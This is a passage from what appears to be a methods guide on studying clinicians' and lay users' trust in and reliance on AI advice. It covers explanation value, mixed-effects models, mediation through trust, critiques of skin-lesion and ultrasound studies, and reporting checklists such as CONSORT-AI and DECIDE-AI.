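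Cases supply many more values, because each one has its own confidence score and heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues used 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset, enough for a correlation of about 0.16 to be statistically significant. But cases also differ in difficulty. A clear photograph of a typical melanoma may get a high confidence score and a neat heatmap, and people may classify it correctly without using either. The relationship may also hold for only one kind of case. When Liedeker and colleagues correlated metrics with users' ratings in three datasets, the size and direction of the correlations changed between datasets, with an average standard deviation of 0.31.

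Combining direct manipulation with many cases avoids most of these problems. The researcher prepares a faithful and a degraded heatmap for every case, then shows each participant half the cases with the faithful heatmap and half with the degraded one. Different participants get different halves, so every case appears with both heatmaps and its difficulty affects both conditions equally.

### Checking whether an explanation could help

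Before running such a study, researchers can check whether an explanation has any room to improve decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define three values of an explanation, all measured by how well decisions score:

- The theoretical value is how much better an ideal decision-maker would score with all the information in each case than with only the overall frequencies, such as the share of moles that are melanomas.
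- The human-complementary value is how much better the ideal decision-maker would score with all the information in each case than with only the decision a person made without the explanation.
- The behavioural value is how much better real people score with the explanation than without it.

Every explanation has the same theoretical value. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the AI's prediction, because software computes the explanation from those two. It can help real people only by making that information easier to use.

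Suppose half the photographs in a planned study show melanomas. Someone who gave the same answer every time would be right in 50% of cases, and someone who made ideal use of the photographs would be right in 90%, so the theoretical value is 40 percentage points. If people who see the AI's advice without an explanation are already right in 85% of cases, the human-complementary value is only 5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain from an explanation would take roughly 5,000 decisions in each group, even if every decision were independent, so the researcher would do better to choose harder cases.

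Researchers can estimate the theoretical value from labelled cases alone, without participants. To estimate the human-complementary value, they also need human decisions, either existing ones or ones from a small pilot without explanations. Both estimates depend on how well the researcher can estimate ideal performance. Because no two photographs are identical, the researcher has to group similar ones, or the ideal decision-maker could score perfectly by memorising the answer for each photograph.

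Guo and colleagues applied the three values to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Their own decisions already reflected almost all the information in the explanations, and none of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without explanations, which left much room for improvement. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Without the random heatmaps for comparison, researchers would have credited the whole gain to what the explanations showed about the model.

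### The mixed model

Once the data are in, the analysis should use one row for each person and case. The researcher attaches the system-side value to the case, so it repeats for everyone who saw that case:

| Person | Case | AI right? | AI confidence | Switched? | Trust in this advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 90% | Yes | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | No | 70% | No | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 90% | No | 4 |
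| 2 | 2 | No | 70% | No | 4 |

These rows are not independent, since one person's decisions resemble each other and so do different people's decisions about one case. A mixed model allows for both. For decisions where the user's first answer differed from the advice, it could be:

log odds of switching = (β₀ + u₀) + (β₁ + u₁) × R + (β₂ + u₂) × K + (β₃ + u₃) × R × K + w

R is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong. K is the AI's confidence, measured in steps of 10 percentage points above or below 70%, so 90% confidence gives K = 2. The β coefficients, called fixed effects, describe the average person. The u and w terms are random effects. Each u is one person's departure from that average, and w is one case's tendency to make people switch.

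If the estimates are β₀ = −1.0, β₁ = 0.6, β₂ = 0.5 and β₃ = 0.3, the model predicts the following for an average person and case:

| AI confidence | Switches to wrong advice | Switches to right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 70% | 27% | 40% |
| 90% | 50% | 77% |

β₀ sets the 27% in the middle row. With β₁ at 0.6, the odds of switching at 70% confidence are 1.8 times as high for right advice as for wrong advice, so users recognise right advice by something other than the score. For wrong advice, β₂ multiplies the odds of switching by 1.65 for each 10-point increase in confidence. The interaction, β₃, raises that factor to 2.2 for right advice, so these users can tell right advice from wrong when the AI is confident but not when it is unsure.

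If β₁ and β₃ were both 0, users would follow the score alone. The score could still help them if it discriminates well, because right answers would then have higher confidence on average. To test whether a new display helps users choose, the researcher adds a term for the display and its interaction with R. The display term alone shows whether people switch more often to wrong advice, and the interaction shows whether the effect on right advice is larger. The same model works for trust, with the trust rating replacing the log odds on the left side of the equation.

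The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ are random slopes, which let people differ in how they respond to correctness and confidence. If u₂ has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of people become less likely to switch to wrong advice as the AI's confidence rises, although the average effect is clearly positive. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the danger of omitting slopes with an invented test of two cat foods, in which seven cats eat 56 measured meals. Some cats eat more than others, and some prefer one recipe. A model without slopes accounts only for the difference in appetite, so it treats repeated meals by one fussy cat as independent evidence about all cats. In the paper's simulations, such models could produce far too many false positives.

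Cases need the same care, because *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that results can be badly biased when an analysis ignores that the cases are only a sample. Suppose everyone sees the same 15 cases, 11 with right advice and 4 with wrong advice, and w has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of β₁ cannot fall below about 0.58, however many people take part, so an estimate of 0.6 could easily be chance. With 40 cases of each kind, the limit is 0.22.

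*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people responding to 40 stimuli. A reliance study may need more, because a yes-or-no decision carries less information than a reaction time. Researchers can estimate how many they need by simulating many datasets from the equation with plausible coefficients, running the planned analysis on each, and counting how often it detects the effect.

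Adding more cases does not correct a badly chosen set. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that researchers should first make sure that their stimuli work for the hypothesised reason. If every high-confidence case is also easy for people, the results will be misleading whether the study uses 40 cases or 400.

The full model can also be too complicated for the data. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* notes that when some slopes barely vary, including every random slope can reduce statistical power, and the software may fail to find a solution. The researcher can first drop the correlations between random effects, but should keep the slope for the effect under test as long as possible.

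### Opposite responses behind an average

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why analysts should estimate differences between people separately. The researchers asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head, so judging age by eye was unfamiliar. The participants first worked alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and explanations that compared parts of the image with similar parts of training images. The stages were at least a day apart.

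The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and then to 14.3 with explanations. The last change was not significant, so a reader of the averages might conclude that explanations made little difference to anyone. Individual changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse:

| Clinician | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
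| Change in error (days) | −7.1 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −2.8 | −1.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +4.4 | +4.6 |

Two clinicians' performance moved in opposite directions because explanations changed how closely each followed the model. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so following it more closely usually helped. With explanations, Clinician 0's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images, while Clinician 8's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinician 8 wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

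Nicolson and colleagues compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each. Comparing each clinician's own results across stages gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The result is therefore compatible with a useful average benefit or with none. Some of the variation between clinicians is noise, and a mixed model with a random slope for explanations could estimate how much.

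The explanations always came last, so practice may account for part of any improvement. Randomly choosing which images came with explanations would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of practice. Nicolson and colleagues found that the clinicians' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but with ten people, only a correlation stronger than ±0.63 would have been significant. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error), but a hospital would need to predict who will benefit before giving them the tool.

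### Mediation through trust

Nicolson and colleagues expected explanations to increase trust, which would increase reliance and so improve performance. Mediation analysis is the usual way to test such a chain. It estimates how much of a display's effect on reliance runs through trust:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is the display's effect on trust, and b is how much reliance changes with each additional point of trust among people who saw the same display. If a new confidence score raises trust by 0.5 points, and each point of trust goes with 6 percentage points more switching, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 6 = 3 percentage points. If switching rose by 10 percentage points in total, the other 7 would be attributed to something other than trust.

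Random assignment allows a causal estimate of the condition's effect on trust (a), but not of trust's effect on switching (b), because nobody assigned people their level of trust. People who doubt their own ability may both trust an AI more and switch more often, which would make b positive even if trust had no influence. If people are asked about trust after their final answer, as in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the direction of the effect is unclear. Asking just before the final answer may make people think about trust when they otherwise would not.

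Mediation analysis is better at weakening an explanation than at proving one. If a display clearly changes reliance, but a precise estimate of its effect on trust (a) is close to zero, then trust as the questionnaire measures it probably does not explain the change. The clinicians' results are too imprecise to support that conclusion. When they saw explanations, their agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and the weight they gave to the model's estimate went from 0.65 to 0.71. Neither change was significant, and a study of ten people could not have ruled out a moderate effect on either measure.

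To test b more directly, researchers would have to change trust on its own, for example by telling half the participants about the AI's good record without changing the display. Even then, a good record gives participants a reason to follow the advice whether or not it changes their trust. Whatever the design, the analysis should treat right and wrong advice separately.

### The skin-lesion study

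Ventura and colleagues collected system-side measures and trust ratings in the same study. Their 418 participants in the UK rated 15 cases each, giving 6,270 rows of data. Before the rating task, each of five groups read a different introduction. One introduction had no example predictions. The others showed two confident examples, two unconfident ones, one of each, or one of each plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot. Each participant then saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the AI performed.

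The researchers measured trust calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance on the cases that person saw. If someone's trust averages 70 out of 100 and the AI was right in 12 of their 15 cases (80%), the distance is 10 points. They calculated this distance with six performance measures, including accuracy and the share of melanomas the AI found. The table shows how much of the variation between people the set of cases explained, and how much more the introduction explained. The figures for distance are averages over the six calculations.

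| Measure | Set of cases | Introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in predictions, rating | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Trust in predictions, distance | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy, rating | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Estimated accuracy, distance | 33.1% | 3.1% |
| Trust in the whole system, rating | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Trust in the whole system, distance | 12.4% | 1.5% |

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases influenced participants more than the introduction did, and that participants seemed to notice how good the predictions in their set were. But the large percentages largely result from how distance is calculated. Distance is the rating minus the AI's performance, which differed between sets, so the distances would differ between sets even if the ratings did not. People's average ratings had a standard deviation of 13 points. If the AI's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points between sets,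 the sets would explain about 32% of the variation in distance even if nobody had noticed any difference. The problem is clear in the scores for trust in the whole system, where the set of cases explained almost none of the variation in the scores but 12.4% of the variation in their distances. Participants who did notice would have moved their ratings towards the AI's performance, which would reduce the variation in distance that the sets explain.

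The ratings are a fairer basis for comparison, and the cases and the introduction affected them about equally. Most of the published models use each person's average over 15 cases, so they cannot show whether people trusted right predictions more than wrong ones. Correlating average trust with accuracy across the five sets would have the same problem as comparing four methods. There are so few data points that the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. A mixed model of all 6,270 rows would be a much better test.

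People trusted the AI's predictions more after an introduction that demonstrated its limitations than after one without examples (average ratings of 73 and 67). The demonstration itself may have contributed little to this difference, because people who saw the same kind of examples without it gave an average rating of 71, which was not significantly different from 73 (p = .42).

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but they could not fit a reliable model of calibration over time. The finding therefore rests on the trust ratings alone, which fell by about 3 points from the first case to the last. Once the model included the introductions, this fall was no longer significant, but the estimate was the same size and described only one of the five groups. Participants also had little chance to learn, because only the researchers knew the correct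 diagnoses. In Li and Steyvers's practice experiment, people improved because they saw after every trial whether the AI had been right.

### Whether trust and accuracy share a scale

Researchers who measure calibration as a distance also assume that 70 points of trust correspond to 70% accuracy, the kind of match that Schlicker and colleagues doubted. Unlike an estimate that the AI is right 70% of the time, a trust rating of 70 cannot be checked against the AI's record, because one person may use it to mean "I would act on this" and another to mean "I would ask a doctor first".

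The choice of conversion can even reverse the conclusion. After the task, participants' trust in the whole system averaged 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 5. Mapping 1 to 0% and 5 to 100% converts this to 72%, while dividing by 5 gives 78%. If the AI were right 75% of the time, participants would appear to trust it too little by the first method and too much by the second.

Participants hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy. Their trust ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with trustworthiness and 0.87 with estimated accuracy, and the correlation between trustworthiness and estimated accuracy was 0.91. Some of this may come from the format, since every case had three similar sliders and some people generally choose higher numbers than others. The overlap may also be reasonable, because a lay user who sees only the panel has little reason to trust a prediction other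 than how accurate it seems. Even a near-perfect correlation does not mean that two ratings share a unit, just as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit rise together but differ in value.

Researchers who want a distance should therefore ask for an estimate they can check, such as how many of the 15 predictions were right or how likely the current one is to be right. For trust, they can use the mixed model to test whether ratings rise when the advice is right or the AI performs better, which doesn't require trust and performance to share a scale. If a user rates every prediction 70 and the AI is right 70% of the time, the distance is zero, but this test would show that the user trusts wrong predictions as much as right ones.

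## Reporting both kinds of evidence together

Few studies report a system's scores together with its users' trust and behaviour, and readers need all three to see how they relate. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in health care. Only 57 explicitly measured trust, some by several methods: 41 used self-reports such as questionnaires, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, 17 recorded behaviour such as how often clinicians overrode the AI, and six related trust to whether the AI was right. Strong and colleagues conclude that this literature cannot establish how far stated trust differs from actual reliance.

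Studies outside medicine have similar gaps. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 empirical studies from 2023 to mid-2025, on systems ranging from chatbots to drones. Twenty-four measured trust by self-report alone, and only five combined self-report with behaviour. Twelve did not define trust, so readers have to guess whether the researchers meant an attitude, an intention or an action.

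Differences in measurement make conflicting results hard to interpret. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies of whether explanations affect clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, did not clearly change in three, and could rise or fall in two. But one study measured trust by radiologists' confidence in their classifications, and another by physicians' intention to use the AI. A third did not clearly report how trust was measured or how many clinicians took part. Few of the ten reported whether the explanations were valid, so a rise in trust could have been good or bad.

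*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these reviews to focus on explanations. It covers 51 studies, 33 of which had ten or fewer clinicians. In 21 studies, the researchers collected clinicians' opinions of the explanations without measuring whether diagnoses changed. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes, and the results were positive in two, negative in two, mixed in one and null in one.

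The count of 23 is probably too high. It includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. But their accuracy was already 87.7% with the prediction alone, and the heatmap added no significant improvement, as Ud Din and colleagues point out elsewhere in their review. The six outcomes they tallied did not include faithfulness, so their counts cannot show whether explanations with better computed scores helped clinicians more.

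### What reporting guidelines cover

Medical researchers use checklists to decide what a paper must contain. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) published CONSORT-AI, a checklist for randomised trials, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. DECIDE-AI covers the first small tests of an AI system in live patient care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*.

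| Evidence | CONSORT-AI | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and discrimination | No specific item | Performance in earlier studies, with no measure named |
| Explanation quality | No item | No item |
| What users saw | The AI's output | The output and how users saw it |
| User behaviour | How the output contributed to decisions | Agreement with the AI, reasons for departing from it, changes of mind |
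| Trust | No item | No item |
| Mental effort | No item | Usability and learning curves, but not load by name |
| AI errors | Analysis of errors, or a reason for omitting it | Errors, their causes and possible harm |
| Access | The AI system or its code | Data and code |

Vasey and colleagues discussed items on trust and how interpretable the output is, but left both out because researchers had no generally accepted way to measure them. They say this reflects a need for more research, not a lack of interest.

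The DECIDE-AI item on agreement comes closest to measuring reliance, but it does not require studies to report agreement separately for correct and incorrect advice. Without that breakdown, displays A and B in the earlier example of 1,000 decisions would look the same.

A separate guideline, TRIPOD, covers calibration and discrimination in studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, it recommends reporting at least these two properties, with confidence intervals and a calibration plot. But the glossary in the 2024 update, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues), defines discrimination as separating people with a condition from people without it. Researchers studying reliance also need to report the AUC for separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones, which can be far lower than the AUC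 for the condition, as in the example of 100 melanomas and 100 moles.

Researchers do not always report what the checklists cover. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, found that 19 early clinical studies reported an average of 30.3% of DECIDE-AI's AI-specific items, compared with 84.7% of its general ones. Nine of the 19 were published before the guideline, so the low figure is not a fair test of its influence. Reporting was more complete in the 65 trials reviewed in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, which had a median concordance of 90% with CONSORT-AI, although only ten explicitly reported using it.

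### What a joint report should contain

A study that measures both the system and its users should report:

- **System-side scores**, computed on the cases users saw and on the full test set, with the number of cases and the method, such as the bins for ECE or the way a deletion test removes inputs.
- **The exact display**, preferably as a screenshot, with the instructions, any training and the point at which the advice appeared.
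- **The trust scale**, with its wording, when users answered it, and its factor structure and reliability in this sample.
- **Reliance**, as counts of each combination of first answer, advice and final answer, separated by whether each was right.
- **Mental load**, with the scoring rule (such as raw or weighted NASA-TLX) and the separate ratings.
- **Unaided accuracy**, for the users and for the AI, on the same cases.
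- **Case-level data**, with one anonymous row for each person and case.

Test-set scores alone can misdescribe what users experienced. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on the test set and always shows 90% confidence, so its ECE is 0. To get enough mistakes to study overreliance, researchers might show participants equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The ECE on those cases is 0.40, so the system the participants used was badly overconfident.

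Other researchers can use the counts to calculate whichever reliance measure they prefer, and case-level data also let them check whether a few people or cases produced the result. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which updates the general trial checklist that CONSORT-AI extends, has a new section on open science, so trials are increasingly expected to share such data.

A simple study design can measure trust and behaviour together. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation for each of 21 fictional patients and rated their trust in it. The researchers knew which recommendations were right, so they could relate correctness to both trust and acceptance. But participants apparently saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, so the study cannot show which decisions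 the AI changed.

### A completed table for displays A and B

The earlier example gave users' decisions with displays A and B but not the confidence scores. Suppose display A shows 70% for every answer. Display B shows 90% for 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 50% for the other 500, of which 250 are right. When users of display B disagree with the AI, they switch to its answer if the display shows 90% and keep their own if it shows 50%.

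| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, cases shown | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, full test set (invented) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| AUC, cases shown | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| AUC, full test set (invented) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AUC, disagreements only | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Users' accuracy before advice | 60% | 60% |
| AI's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Reliance level | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.54 | 0.81 |
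| Relative self-reliance | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Final accuracy | 65.4% | 81.0% |
| Trust, Jian scale, 1 to 7 (invented) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Distrust, Jian scale, 1 to 7 (invented) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Load, raw NASA-TLX, 0 to 100 (invented) | 38 | 43 |

The AUC for disagreements is worth reporting because that is when users have to choose between their own answer and the AI's. With display B, it is higher than the AUC for all cases because the user's own answer is also evidence. Half of all the AI's answers marked 50% are right, but only 52 of the 214 (24%) that users disagree with are. A user who assumed that the AI had a 50% chance of being right in those cases would follow too much wrong advice.

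A real table also needs confidence intervals. For system-side scores, these depend on the number of cases rather than the number of decisions. If the 1,000 decisions came from 100 cases, each seen by ten people, the 95% interval for display B's AUC of 0.74 would run from about 0.65 to 0.83. Treating every decision as a separate case would wrongly narrow it to between 0.71 and 0.77.

If the researchers assigned people to displays at random and the differences are larger than chance would explain, they can conclude:

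- Users followed the AI equally often with both displays, but with display B they accepted more right advice and less wrong advice.
- Display B raised final accuracy by 15.6 percentage points, to a level above that of the AI alone.
- Average trust was the same with both displays, while distrust and mental load were somewhat higher with display B.

They cannot conclude that display B improved accuracy by giving users better-calibrated trust, because one trust score for the whole system cannot show whether users trusted right answers more than wrong ones. Better calibration of the confidence score doesn't explain the improvement either, since the ECE is the same for both displays.

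### When the measures disagree

When a metric improves but users' behaviour does not change, researchers can claim that the improvement had no detectable effect on these users in this task. To claim that any benefit is too small to matter, they need a confidence interval that excludes a useful gain. They also need to know whether users could have benefited. In one hospital study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 45 emergency physicians received an accurate AI's predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays but did not change their diagnoses. Without knowing how accurate the physicians were without the AI, a reader cannot tell whether they ignored useful advice or had little need of it.

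If a display raises trust but people get no better at telling good advice from bad, researchers can claim that it made people more favourable towards the AI, but not that their trust became more appropriate. Final accuracy can still rise, for example when people switch to the AI's answer at random and the AI is right in most disagreements. In that case, the researchers should say that people did better by following a more accurate adviser more often, and report how much additional wrong advice people followed.

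**Better decisions with lower trust.** When a display improves decisions but lowers trust, the fall in trust may be part of the reason it helped. Suppose a new display lowers average trust in right answers from 5.0 to 4.9 and in wrong answers from 4.8 to 3.2. If 70% of the answers are right, average trust falls from 4.94 to 4.39, mostly because users trust the wrong answers less. Researchers who had only the average could not distinguish this from a general loss of trust. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which clinicians' trust dropped sharply after they saw the AI make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected.

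Lower trust can still be a practical problem because users at work may switch the display off, whereas participants in an experiment usually have to look at it. The researchers can claim that people who use the system make better decisions, but they need records of voluntary use to claim that people will keep using it.

Users can feel that they understand a system better without comprehending it better. In another study from the imaging review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's outputs. Researchers who have only ratings should write that users felt they understood the system. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* relied entirely on self-reports and gives the same warning about its measures of understanding, trust calibration and reliance.

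When 28 clinicians assessed breast images with increasingly detailed explanations, their diagnostic accuracy fell, but their trust did not change significantly. This result supports the claim that the added detail harmed decisions on this task. It does not show that unfaithful explanations caused the harm, because the study varied how much information clinicians saw, not how accurately that information described the model.

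In experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggerated confidence scores worsened an uncertainty metric but improved decisions. Researchers may claim a benefit only for the conditions they tested, and these experiments did not include feedback on individual answers.
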